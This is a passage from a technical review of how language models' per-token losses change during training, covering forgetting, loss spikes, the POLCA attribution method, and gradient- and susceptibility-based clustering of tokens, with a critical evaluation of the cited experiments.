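$D$ was higher when the checkpoints were closer together, so many rises soon reverse. A useful check is whether a rise still appears with half of the checkpoints removed. Because $D$ is a total over all tokens, it doesn't identify which groups conflict. To test whether two particular clusters do, a researcher can start from a checkpoint just before the rise, take a small training step on the falling cluster alone, and see whether the loss on the rising cluster increases. A newly forming rule can produce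 the same result, so this test shows that the clusters conflict but not why.

### When the model really forgets

Later training can also overwrite something the model has memorised. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied this in the Pythia models by splitting each change in loss into contributions from different training sequences. The contribution of a sequence $z$ to the loss on a passage $x$ is

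$$I_z(x) = -\lVert \Phi(x) \rVert \, \lVert u_z \rVert \cos(\Phi(x), u_z)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged over the step, and $u_z$ is the part of the update due to $z$. Training subtracts $u_z$ from the weights, so a negative cosine between $\Phi(x)$ and $u_z$ means that training on $z$ raises the loss on $x$.

For memorised passages with more than five copies in the training data, the cosine with updates from other text turned negative at around step 256 and kept falling, so training on other text was pushing the model to forget these passages. Training on the repeated copies probably counteracted this. For memorised passages with five copies or fewer, the cosine stayed near zero. Eichin and colleagues used only 32 passages per group. They also had to simulate the updates, so they measured a tendency to forget rather than actual rises in loss.

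If this tendency is strong enough, the loss on a passage should rise slowly between copies and drop at each new one. Searching the training data for copies would check this. Held-out text should contain few such passages, but licences, famous quotations and other boilerplate can easily end up in it.

Forgetting can also follow a change in the training data, such as a switch to specialised text. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of it to the output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to give each vocabulary item a probability. If a token rarely occurs in the new text, almost every training example pushes its probability down. These pushes are tiny, but the Adam optimiser magnifies them into full-sized updates. Changing one Adam setting for the output embeddings prevented 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in the seven test set-ups where training was stable.

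This kind of forgetting should raise the loss on a vocabulary item in nearly every context, starting when the data change. A wrong rule affects the item's loss only in particular contexts, so comparing several occurrences of the same item can help distinguish the two causes.

### Noise and unstable checkpoints

The loss on an unpredictable token, such as the last digit of a telephone number, can fluctuate around a fixed level. Adding up all the rises without smoothing the curve can give such a token a high forgettability, even though its loss has no lasting rise. For example, a flat curve with independent noise of 0.5 bits at each of 222 checkpoints gets a total of about 62 bits. Smoothing removes most of this, and averaging the token's curves across several runs should flatten the remaining fluctuations.

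Loss spikes are harder to dismiss because they can affect many tokens at once. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on training an open language model, found that most spikes occurred in the first 40 percent of training. It says spikes often come from aggressive learning-rate schedules and from delays in Adam's running averages. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a later set of models trained mostly at a constant learning rate, spikes continued late into training.

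Brief spikes usually fall between checkpoints. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random. *K2-Horizon* flags a spike when the loss is more than five robust standard deviations above its recent level. Researchers with access to the training log can use the same rule to exclude bad checkpoints.

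A spike that greatly raises the loss on a few tokens may barely change the average loss. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that a small subset of tokens, with losses above 100, caused most of the apparent height of fast spikes. If one token in 1,000 jumps to a loss of 100, the average rises by only about 0.1. Those tokens could still form a tight cluster, so the highest losses at each checkpoint are worth checking as well as the average.

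Comparing runs is the best way to rule out instability as the cause of a token's rising loss. In Chang and colleagues' data, the aggregate loss rose briefly around step 500,000 in one run, and researchers can use the other four to check whether a token's rise at that point is due to instability in that run.

### Lost, gained or neither

| Cause | Does the rise recur at the same stage in other runs? | Most useful check | Mechanism |
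|---|---|---|---|
| Learning or outgrowing frequencies | Yes | Subtract the loss predicted from frequency and n-gram probability | Better n-gram prediction, if any |
| Wrong answer from a new rule | Usually | See which token gained the probability, then disable the rule | Gained |
| Opposing groups | Probably not | Look for a mirror-image group and repeated reversals | Neither |
| Overwritten passage | Only if copies appear at similar times | Search the training data for copies | Stored text lost |
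| Change in training data | Yes, if the data change in the same way | Compare the same vocabulary item across contexts | Output vectors damaged |
| Unpredictable token | No | Average the curves across runs | Neither |
| Unstable checkpoint | No | Check neighbouring checkpoints and other runs | Neither |

A cluster of tokens whose loss rises therefore doesn't by itself show that the model lost a mechanism. In ordinary training with a constant data mix, a sudden rise that recurs across runs and remains after the n-gram controls more likely reflects something the model gained. Forgettability correlates well between runs, so many rises are systematic enough to be worth investigating.

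Ablations before and after the rise can show whether the model lost a mechanism that helped on these tokens or gained one that hurts. If, for example, disabling a group of attention heads raises the cluster's loss by 3 bits before the rise but only 0.2 bits after it, the heads have mostly stopped helping with those tokens. This is good evidence of a lost mechanism, unless other heads now perform the same function. If disabling the heads has no effect before the rise but lowers the loss by 2 bits after it, the heads have learned a rule that gives wrong predictions on these tokens. If that rule is useful elsewhere, the same ablation should raise the loss on a cluster whose loss fell at the same time.

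## Separating several learning events within one token's loss

A loss curve shows only the sum of all the changes to a token's loss. If one new mechanism lowers the loss by 2 bits while another raises it by 2 bits, the curve stays flat. If two mechanisms lower the loss at different times, the token's curve resembles those of two groups of tokens, but a clustering algorithm can put the token in only one.

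### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

Borrowing from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token *monogenic* if a single module determines how well the model predicts it, just as a single gene causes some inherited diseases, and *polygenic* if several modules contribute. They drew this distinction for loss across model sizes, using about 10 million tokens and Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings). The loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, so they suggest that most tokens are polygenic.

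A loss curve across model sizes differs from one across checkpoints because each size is a separately trained network. A sharp drop between two sizes could therefore be luck in one run, and Michaud and colleagues say that ruling this out would require several runs per size. They also acknowledge that a gradual curve may not result from discrete modules at all.

The same distinction applies to a single training run. In this invented example, the model learns common word pairs between checkpoints 2 and 3, and learns to copy from earlier text between checkpoints 4 and 5:

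| Token (loss in bits) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "council" in the first "city council" | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "haven" in the second "Quillhaven" | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| "council" in the second "city council" | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The last token benefits from both events, and its curve correlates at 0.87 with each of the other two. K-means assigns it to one of their groups more or less arbitrarily. HDBSCAN, the density-based algorithm, might label it an outlier. Either way, the clustering doesn't show that the token shares something with both groups. Michaud and colleagues say that clustering tokens by skill assumes they are monogenic, an assumption they call "likely unrealistic".

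The opposite mistake is to assume that a token with a single drop depends on a single mechanism. Wang and colleagues suggest that a token becomes easy only once the model has learned every regularity $r$ that the prediction needs. The token's learning time is then that of the last regularity:

$$\tau(x) \approx \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}(x)} \tau(r)$$

Learning part of what a prediction requires lowers the loss on some tokens but may not on others. Knowing that a city name comes next lowers the loss on "Tokyo" even if the model doesn't know which city. But doing half of a modular arithmetic problem correctly may be no better than guessing. In that case, the loss on the answer drops only once, when the model learns the missing half, and the curve doesn't show the earlier learning.

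### How POLCA splits up a loss curve

Kangaslahti and colleagues try to separate the events by asking which changes to the weights lowered a token's loss. Their method builds on *loss change allocation* (LCA), which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, developed to divide each change in the average training loss among a network's individual weights. Over a small training step, the share of weight $j$ is its gradient times its movement:

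$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\left(\theta_{t+1,j}-\theta_{t,j}\right)$$

A negative share means moving this weight helped lower the loss. For small enough steps, the shares add up to the total change in loss.

Kangaslahti and colleagues call their version *Projection-Oriented Loss Change Allocation*, or POLCA. It examines each token's loss instead of the average loss, and it uses *directions* instead of single weights. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to all the weights at once, such as raising one weight by 0.6 and lowering another by 0.8. The method has six steps.

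1. **Choose the directions.** The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and its top eigenvector is the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. At regular points in training, POLCA removes the directions it has already chosen from the Hessian and adds the top eigenvector of what remains. The chosen directions are therefore all perpendicular to each other.
2. **Multiply gradient by movement.** For each token and each direction $b$, POLCA multiplies the slope of the token's loss along $b$ by the distance the weights moved along $b$ before the next checkpoint.
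3. **Add a curvature term.** The slope changes as the weights move, so POLCA adds a correction for this.
4. **Accumulate.** Adding up the contributions from the start of training gives the token's *projected loss* along $b$, one curve per direction.
5. **Filter.** POLCA discards every direction along which the average projected loss rises. For each remaining direction, it also discards the tokens whose own projected loss rises.
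6. **Cluster.** HDBSCAN groups the remaining curves separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several clusters.

If $m_b = \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$ is the movement along $b$, steps 2 and 3 give

$$\text{POLCA}(x,b;\theta_t) = \langle b, \nabla \ell_x(\theta_t)\rangle\, m_b + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_t(x,b)\, m_b^2$$

where $\ell_x$ is the token's loss and $\lambda_t(x,b)$ is its curvature along $b$. Computing this curvature for every token would take too long. Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it by taking the curvature of the average loss and multiplying it by a ratio: the change in the token's slope divided by the change in the average slope. (The formula in the main text has losses in this ratio, but the derivation in the appendix uses gradients, which is the version that makes sense.) If the estimate is accurate, the whole expression reduces to the movement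 times the average of the token's slopes at the start and end of the interval.

### An example with two directions

In an invented example, a token's loss falls from 11 nats to 8, 5 and 2 over three intervals. The curve is a straight line, with no sign of separate events. The token's curvature is 8 along direction 1 and −4 along direction 2.

| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
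| Direction 1: slope at start | −8 | −4 | 0 |
| Direction 1: movement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Direction 1: slope × movement | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Direction 1: curvature term | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Direction 1: contribution** | **−3** | **−1** | **0** |
| Direction 2: slope at start | −3 | −3 | −5 |
| Direction 2: movement | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Direction 2: slope × movement | 0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Direction 2: curvature term | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
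| **Direction 2: contribution** | **0** | **−2** | **−3** |
| **Change in loss** | **−3** | **−3** | **−3** |

The projected loss along direction 1 starts at 0, then goes to −3, −4 and −4, so most of its fall comes early. Along direction 2 it starts at 0, then goes to 0, −2 and −5, so its fall comes late. The token can therefore join one cluster of tokens that improved along direction 1 and another of tokens that improved along direction 2. Without the curvature term, the method would attribute a fall of 6 nats to direction 1 instead of 4.

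Kangaslahti and colleagues assume that synchronised changes point to a shared breakthrough, and they apply this assumption to projected losses too. The table also shows a weakness in this assumption, because the movement rows would be the same for every token. If the weights move along a direction only between steps 2,000 and 2,200, every token's projected loss along it can change only between those steps, so shared timing is partly built into the method. The slopes provide the real evidence, because tokens with similar slopes would benefit by similar amounts from the same change to the weights.

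POLCA also can't separate skills that help only in combination. Suppose the loss on an answer is $9 - 6uv$, where $u$ and $v$ measure the model's progress along two directions and both start at 0. If $u$ rises to 1 first, the loss stays at 9 and POLCA attributes no change to $u$. When $v$ then rises to 1, the loss falls to 3 and POLCA attributes all 6 nats to $v$. If $v$ rose first, POLCA would attribute the whole drop to $u$. For tokens like those Wang and colleagues describe, POLCA finds whichever skill came last, as the ordinary loss curve does.

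### The addition experiment

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on the three-digit addition task of Chen, Roberts and colleagues. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters for 10,000 steps and tracked 5,000 output tokens, four for each of 1,250 sums. They added one direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50.

Each output token has two labels, its digit position and whether the model has to carry a 1 into that position. In 907 + 526 = 1433, for example, only the thousands and tens digits receive a carry.

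Clustering the ordinary loss curves produced only two clusters and recovered digit position but not carrying. In the table, homogeneity is the share of the best cluster's tokens that receive a carry, and recall is the share of all carry tokens that fall in that cluster. The last column gives the share of clusters with a *hidden breakthrough*, meaning that their sharpest bend comes, on average, after step 1,000, when the mean loss has levelled off.

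| Curves used for clustering | Homogeneity | Recall | Hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0% |
| Change in loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0% |
| Squared slope along each POLCA direction | 0.664 | 0.947 | 28.4% |
| LCA for the 50 largest weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 1.9% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 0.948 | 0.767 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 35.5% |
| POLCA, checkpoints in random order | 0.856 | 0.699 | 30.4% |
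| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 3.1% |

The scores exclude clusters whose carries are mostly into the thousands place. A carry into that place means the first digit of the answer is 1, so it would be too easy to find.

The score of 0.514 is barely better than the chance level of about 0.47 mentioned earlier, which is the average of the carry rates for tens and hundreds digits. A carry into the tens place occurs when the two ones digits add up to at least 10. This is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so the probability is 0.45. A carry into the hundreds place occurs when the tens digits add up to at least 10, or when they add up to exactly 9 and also receive a carry:

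$$0.45 + 0.10 \times 0.45 = 0.495$$

These rates require only that the ones and tens digits are uniformly random, so allowing leading zeros doesn't change them.

### Is 0.973 a fair score?

The POLCA score is the best result from many attempts. With three clusters in each, 50 directions would give 150 chances to find a good cluster, compared with two for the ordinary loss curves. Luck alone can't explain the difference, because the best of 150 random samples, each containing 150 tens and hundreds digits, would typically have a homogeneity of only about 0.58. The next two POLCA scores, from other clusters, were 0.946 and 0.903, so the top result isn't a fluke.

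The filter is a more serious concern. For each direction, it removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens because their projected loss rose. Suppose a direction helps 80 percent of the tokens that receive a carry and 20 percent of those that don't. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, the filter leaves 800 with a carry and 200 without, so the homogeneity is 0.80 before clustering. The same filter would remove almost no ordinary loss curves, because nearly all of them fall. A fairer comparison would report the share of carries among the tokens that pass the filter and how much the clustering adds.

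If the sign of a token's projected loss separates carries from non-carries, the direction still contains information about carrying. But the separation would come from the token's gradient, not from the shape or timing of its curve.

Kangaslahti and colleagues take the removals to mean that any one direction is irrelevant to many tokens. However, a direction that affected tokens at random would also raise the projected loss on about half of them. Lan and colleagues found a similar balance in image classifiers, where only 50 to 58 percent of the weights helped lower the loss in a typical step. The filter may also remove informative tokens. For example, a copying rule that helps with "Dursleys" but hurts on "Potter" would lower the projected loss on "Dursleys" and raise it on "Potter", so the filter would discard "Potter".

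The recall of 0.736 leaves out the tokens that HDBSCAN marked as outliers, so the share of *all* carry tokens in the best cluster is lower.

In a model with 9.5 million parameters, 50 random directions account on average for only about 0.0005 percent of the change in loss, but they still produced a cluster with a homogeneity of 0.902. The model can't have learned carrying mainly along any of them, so a homogeneous cluster doesn't show that the model learned the skill along the cluster's direction. More likely, tokens with a carry have similar gradients, and even a random projection preserves some of that similarity.

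The settings also favoured POLCA to some extent. Kangaslahti and colleagues tuned HDBSCAN on this task, and they chose the Hessian eigenvectors over several other ways of building the directions because the eigenvectors worked best on it. All the scores come from a single model, so a second training run would be a useful check.

### What counts as a hidden breakthrough

Random directions scored 3.1 percent on hidden breakthroughs, compared with 35.5 percent for POLCA. This is the best evidence that the Hessian directions matter, although the measure is quite permissive.

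The method finds the sharpest bend in each token's curve, however small, and averages the steps where these bends occur. A curve that only wobbles still has a sharpest bend, which will probably fall after step 1,000 because 90 percent of the training run does. The average can also be misleading. If the sharpest bend comes at step 200 for 80 percent of a cluster's tokens and at step 5,000 for the rest, the average is step 1,160, which is late enough for the cluster to count as having a hidden breakthrough.

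The choice of directions also makes late bends more likely. About 45 of the 50 directions come from checkpoints after step 1,000, each chosen because the loss curved sharply along it at that checkpoint. Weights often swing back and forth along such directions, which can bend the projected loss even if the model learns no new skill. Even the squared slope, which doesn't measure a change in loss, gave 28.4 percent. Kangaslahti and colleagues suspect that most of the difference comes from how they built the directions.

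The comparison with ordinary loss curves is weak because those curves formed only two clusters, so "0 percent" means none out of two. A stricter measure would require the bend to be several times larger than the noise, use the median step instead of the average, and check that the same tokens bend at a similar stage in another run.

### Do these directions capture the learning?

The case for using Hessian eigenvectors goes back to *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), which found that soon after training starts, the gradient lies mostly within a few directions of high curvature. This gave reason to expect most learning to happen in those directions.

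Later experiments suggest otherwise. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), restricting updates to the directions of highest curvature stopped the training loss from falling further, and removing those directions from the updates left the fall in loss unchanged. *BSFA* (2025) reports that changing the size of updates along the high-curvature directions barely affected training speed, while changing it along all the others affected it markedly. The gradient can be large along a direction in which the weights mostly move back and forth.

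Kangaslahti and colleagues expect the very top eigenvectors to reflect oscillation, so they discard directions whose average projected loss rises. Collecting directions throughout training also helps, because each new one must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. But an oscillating direction can easily end with a small net fall in loss and pass the filter.

One could check how much of the learning the directions cover by adding up a token's projected losses over all of them and comparing the total with its actual loss curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it isn't clear how much their 50 directions cover. They report that the curves are nearly the same with and without the curvature term (cosine similarity 0.99987, assuming the two column headings in the published table are swapped). The curvature term therefore seems unimportant along these directions, but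 this result doesn't show whether it matters in the rest of the weight space.

Lan and colleagues made the comparison for LCA and found that multiplying gradient by movement at every training step overstated the total fall in loss by 75 percent in their best case and by about 4,250 percent in their worst. The errors didn't cancel out, because the loss tended to curve upwards, so each step lowered it less than the starting slope implied. Using extra gradients from within each step brought the error below 1 percent.

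POLCA may have this problem to a lesser degree, since its models trained with a very low learning rate. But its plots for the addition model include a direction along which the projected loss falls by about 4 nats, apparently more than the full loss of those tokens at the start of training. Rises in loss along other directions could account for the difference, or the approximation could be overstating the fall. Plotting the unexplained remainder for each cluster would help distinguish these explanations.

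### The English experiment

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens, using checkpoints 200 steps apart. They report using 30 directions, one every 750 steps. That would take 22,500 steps, but training lasted 14,000, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Ordinary text has no correct skill labels, so the researchers used parts of speech to label the clusters. For each cluster, they looked at the token itself and the three tokens before it. If one or two parts of speech covered at least 70 percent of the cluster at one of these four positions, they gave the cluster a simple label, such as "one token after punctuation". They then refined the labels by hand, using each cluster's most frequent tokens and the ten contexts closest to its centre.

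After they removed four directions along which the average loss rose, 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple label. Kangaslahti and colleagues describe these examples from two of them:

| Direction | Cluster | Context near the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | "from" and "the" after the first clause | "the struggle for independence of Peru **from**" |
| 13 | comma after a parenthetical phrase | "based in Leagrave, in Luton**,**" |
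| 13 | repeated line break | the end of a paragraph about a school |
| 23 | noun phrase in apposition | "A diaeresis, a type of **diacritic**" |
| 23 | other phrase after a comma | "introductory notes to **the**" |
| 23 | repeated line break | the end of a paragraph about a film |

Clustering the ordinary loss curves found only one fairly simple skill, continuing multi-token nouns. Its breakthroughs all came very early in training.

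Some of the labels fit loosely. Of the three contexts shown for the apposition cluster, only the diaeresis example is a typical apposition. The other two are titles or subtitles that follow a colon. The model may treat both constructions alike, or the cluster may actually consist of tokens that follow certain punctuation marks.

The two phrase clusters along direction 23 are the mirrored pair mentioned earlier as a possible case of opposing signals. However, the filter should already have removed tokens whose projected loss rose overall, so any remaining rises must be temporary. The effects are also small. Along direction 23, the projected losses change by only about 0.1 nats, for tokens whose full loss starts at around 10 nats. Along direction 13, they change by about 0.5 nats.

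### What would random clusters score?

Whether 22 out of 26 is impressive depends on how often a meaningless cluster would get a simple label. Random clusters would almost never get one. If the two most common parts of speech make up 40 percent of the text, their share of a random sample of 300 tokens would have to be more than ten standard deviations above expected to reach 70 percent.

Clusters of loss-related curves are never completely random, because they tend to group tokens of similar frequency, and the most common tokens belong to only a few parts of speech. A cluster made up mostly of commas or line breaks automatically gets a simple label. The line-break clusters along directions 13 and 23 may contain little more than a single vocabulary item.

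Each direction also gets several chances to pass. With three clusters and four positions, there are 12. If we treat these as independent, a modest chance of passing by accident at each position adds up quickly:

| Chance of a simple label at one position | Directions expected to pass, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3 |
| 5% | 12 |
| 10% | 19 |

The result of 22 would be strong evidence if the accidental rate were 1 percent, but weak evidence if it were 10 percent. A researcher could measure this rate by replacing every token in a cluster with a random token of similar frequency and applying the same labelling rule. This control is limited because hardly any vocabulary items are as common as the comma. Repeating the analysis with each vocabulary item limited to a few appearances per cluster would help.

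Running the whole procedure with random directions would be an even better test. The published comparisons of different directions cover only the addition task, where random directions gave nearly as homogeneous a cluster as POLCA did. If random directions also gave simple labels for around 20 of 26 directions on English text, the labels would be weak evidence about the Hessian directions in particular.

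The labelling rule can also miss real skills that don't depend on any particular part of speech, such as completing a repeated name. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that the four directions without a simple label may well contain meaningful clusters that the rule can't detect.

### Cost and larger models

POLCA needs much more computation than clustering ordinary loss curves. The full Hessian of even the addition model would have about 90 trillion entries, so Kangaslahti and colleagues compute its top eigenvectors without storing the matrix. They must also compute the slope of every token's loss along every direction at every checkpoint.

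The POLCA paper identifies two main obstacles to using the method on larger models: computing the directions and saving enough checkpoints. It gives an optimistic outlook for finding directions with less compute, because the alternatives tested reduced homogeneity only slightly. But random directions, the only tested alternative that takes little compute, missed nearly all the late breakthroughs that POLCA is meant to find. Shuffling the checkpoints saves no computation because it still requires Hessian eigenvectors.

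The spacing of the checkpoints may be the harder problem. In the addition experiment, measurements were 20 steps apart according to the text and 5 according to the table of settings, while most public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. A slope measured at one checkpoint may be a poor guide to what happens over the next 1,000 steps, and a single curvature term is unlikely to correct for that.

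One way around this is to measure the effect of each movement directly. Starting from the weights at one checkpoint, a researcher can add only the movement along direction $b$ and run the model again:

$$c_b(x,t) = \ell_x(\theta_t + m_b\, b) - \ell_x(\theta_t)$$

This requires no gradients and no approximation along the direction. The contributions still won't add up exactly to the change in loss, because changes along different directions interact, but the difference is easy to measure and report. With 50 directions and Pythia's 154 checkpoints, the method would take about 7,650 passes over the chosen text. For a million tokens in whole sequences, those passes would use roughly 1 percent of the computation used to train the model. Storing 50 directions for a model with a billion parameters would take about 200 gigabytes.

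The same approach can directly test a POLCA cluster. Removing all movement along one direction from the final weights should raise the loss much more on the cluster's tokens than on other tokens of similar frequency and difficulty. In the addition model, the loss should rise sharply on tens digits that receive a carry but barely change on other tens digits. If it rises equally on both, the direction matters for addition in general, and the homogeneous cluster doesn't show that the model learned carrying along that direction.

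## Comparing clusters with groupings made from the model's internals

POLCA uses the model's weights, but it groups tokens by when their losses changed. To test whether tokens whose losses fell together share a mechanism, a researcher needs another grouping of the same tokens that isn't based on timing. The researcher can make one from either gradients or susceptibilities, which both measure how predictions depend on the weights.

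### Why matching losses are not enough

Two models can have the same loss on every token and still compute their predictions differently. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) gives the example of two systems that answer every question in addition modulo $p$ with the same confidence. One stores a separate answer for each pair of numbers, so changing one answer leaves the rest unchanged. The other applies a single rule, so changing the rule affects many answers at once.

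For $p = 5$, there are 25 questions. Each has five possible answers whose probabilities add up to 1, so four of the probabilities can vary freely. The lookup table can change in 25 × 4 = 100 independent ways. In the other system, an answer's probability depends only on how far it is from the correct one, so the system can change in four independent ways.

Loss curves may not show whether a model has learned a rule or memorised each answer separately. If all 25 questions are equally common, a model that memorises each one separately could improve on all of them at about the same time, and their curves would form a neat cluster.

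Tokens that depend on different mechanisms, such as one for copying names and one for counting spaces, can also share a cluster if the mechanisms form during the same period of training.

### Grouping tokens by their gradients

A token's gradient $g$ gives the rate at which its loss changes with each weight. After a training step of size $\eta$ on token $i$ alone, the loss on token $j$ changes by about

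$$\Delta \ell_j \approx -\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$$

Training on one token therefore helps another if their gradients point in similar directions. A shared rule should create this kind of link, and a lookup table shouldn't. Michaud and colleagues used gradients to group tokens by the module that predicts them:

1. Compute each token's gradient in the trained model, leaving out the embedding, output and normalisation weights.
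2. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that the product of two gradients is the cosine $c$ of the angle between them.
3. Convert each cosine to a similarity, $1 - \arccos(c)/\pi$. This is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
4. Apply *spectral clustering*, which treats the similarities as links in a network and divides the network where the links are weak.

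They divided 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters, many of which had a clear theme. One cluster contained different numbers that each continued a sequence. Most clusters, however, contained predictions of a single token, usually for the same reason. In a model trained on children's stories, one cluster consisted of "time" after "Once upon a".

The method has serious limits as a check on loss-curve clusters. Michaud and colleagues used only the smallest Pythia model and kept only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, meaning the model gave the right answer a probability above 90 percent. For the children's stories, the cutoff was 1 bit, or a probability of 50 percent. Both cutoffs exclude tokens like "Potter", whose loss rises because of a useful rule. They also excluded tokens from the Pythia sample that the model could predict by copying a repeated three-token sequence, partly because these were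 hard to cluster in early experiments. As a result, copying, the best-understood mechanism, is mostly missing from the Pythia clusters.

The way gradients work may explain both the trouble with copying and the many single-token clusters. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix, and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for the matrix is $\delta x^{\top}$. For two tokens, the product of these gradients is

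$$g_i \cdot g_j = (\delta_i \cdot \delta_j)(x_i \cdot x_j)$$

Suppose one induction head copies both "haven" and "leys". It does the same job each time but has to raise the probability of different tokens, so $\delta_i \cdot \delta_j$ may be close to zero. Two predictions of "the" have similar $\delta$ vectors even if different mechanisms in the model produce them. Leaving out the output weights doesn't remove this effect, because $\delta$ still depends on which token is correct. Michaud and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

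The method was tested on the 500 small puzzles with known frequencies. Gradients from the same puzzle were more similar on average than gradients from different puzzles, but the cluster sizes didn't reproduce the known frequencies. The sizes should have fallen with rank as a power law with exponent 1.4, but the measured exponent was about 1.1.

Gradients also change during training. *ClusterUCB* (2025) grouped fine-tuning examples by their gradients at the start of training, and on most benchmarks the groups became less useful as training continued. To explain a drop in loss, it is better to compute gradients at a checkpoint near the drop than at the end of training.

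### What a susceptibility measures

A *susceptibility* measures how one component of a model responds when the data shift slightly towards a particular token in context. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define it for a component $C$, such as an attention head, and a token $y$ after context $x$:

$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy} - L\right]$$

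Here $\ell_{xy}$ is the token's loss, $L$ is the average loss, and $\phi_C$ is the increase in average loss when only the weights of $C$ move away from their trained values. To estimate the covariance, Baker and colleagues move the weights randomly near their trained values, favouring settings with a low average loss, and record the losses as they go. The covariance gives the response to a very small shift in the data, so they don't have to retrain the model on shifted data.

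A simplified example uses four invented settings of an induction head's weights:

| Loss (nats) | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | |
| "leys" in a repeated "Dursleys" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −0.11 |
| "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" | 8 | 7.5 | 7 | 6.5 | +0.08 |

As the head gets worse at its job, the loss on "leys" rises and the loss on "Potter" falls. A negative susceptibility therefore suggests that the head supports the prediction, and a positive one suggests that it opposes it. (In practice, Baker and colleagues first subtract each head's average over all tokens.)

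Each token has one susceptibility per component, and tokens with similar lists of susceptibilities probably depend on the components in similar ways. As with loss curves, an ordinary distance will put "leys" and "Potter" far apart even though the same head affects both.

### Finding the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues applied the method to the two-layer model with 3 million parameters that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text and ran a principal component analysis on the susceptibilities for each layer.

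The first component was nearly uniform across heads and roughly separated the starts of words from their ends. It explained 95.3 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99.1 percent in the second. The second component separated word endings from *induction patterns*, which are repeated token pairs that aren't common in general. It gave positive weights to the heads in the known induction circuit and negative weights to all the others. The weights had these signs in all four training runs.

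But the second component explained only 1.8 percent of the variance in the first layer and 0.4 percent in the second. Clustering the raw susceptibilities would mostly group tokens by their scores on the first component, much as clustering raw losses mostly groups tokens by difficulty.

Susceptibilities barely correlated with the tokens' losses, which makes them useful as an independent check. They also barely correlated with the change in loss after ablating a head, so they can't replace an ablation.

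In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) plotted the same model's susceptibilities at four training checkpoints. They used UMAP, which places tokens with similar susceptibilities near each other, and coloured the tokens by type.

| Step | Induction patterns | Spaces that follow other spaces |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | mixed with other tokens | mixed with other tokens |
| 9,000 | still mixed | in a separate group |
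| 17,500 | clearly separated from word endings | reattached to the other tokens at one end |
| 49,900 | separated | attached at both ends |

Induction patterns separated during the same stage in which Hoogland and colleagues saw induction heads form. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the share of these tokens' variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent.

The spaces show why tokens that change at the same time may not reflect the same structure. Their position in the plot depended on how many spaces came before them, which suggests that the model had learned to count spaces. Their susceptibilities began to change around step 1,000 and those of induction patterns around step 2,000, and both kept changing for thousands of steps, so two apparently different structures were developing at once. Wang, Baker and colleagues didn't cluster loss curves, so it isn't clear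 whether the losses on these tokens also fell together. UMAP can distort distances, which makes the plots better for spotting possible groups than for confirming them.

### Clusters in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used susceptibilities to cluster the tokens themselves. They computed 32 susceptibilities for each of 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M. Subtracting each token's average removed the uniform response that had dominated the small model. They then linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and looked for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

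This produced 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each. If no token is in two clusters, they cover about 64 percent of the sample. In most of 30 randomly chosen clusters, a single theme described more than 90 percent of the members.

Many clusters contain only one target token. These include seven of the 12 examples that Gordon and colleagues highlight, such as the exponent "2" and the comma in lists of email addresses. All members of such a cluster have the same frequency, so a match with a loss-curve cluster would be weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

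Other clusters are more informative. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for formatting fall into different clusters, and frequency can't explain that split. One cluster groups the letters "h", "u", "y", "o" and "w" when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would". The subject of the text could still explain some of these groupings, since multiplication signs mostly occur in mathematics.

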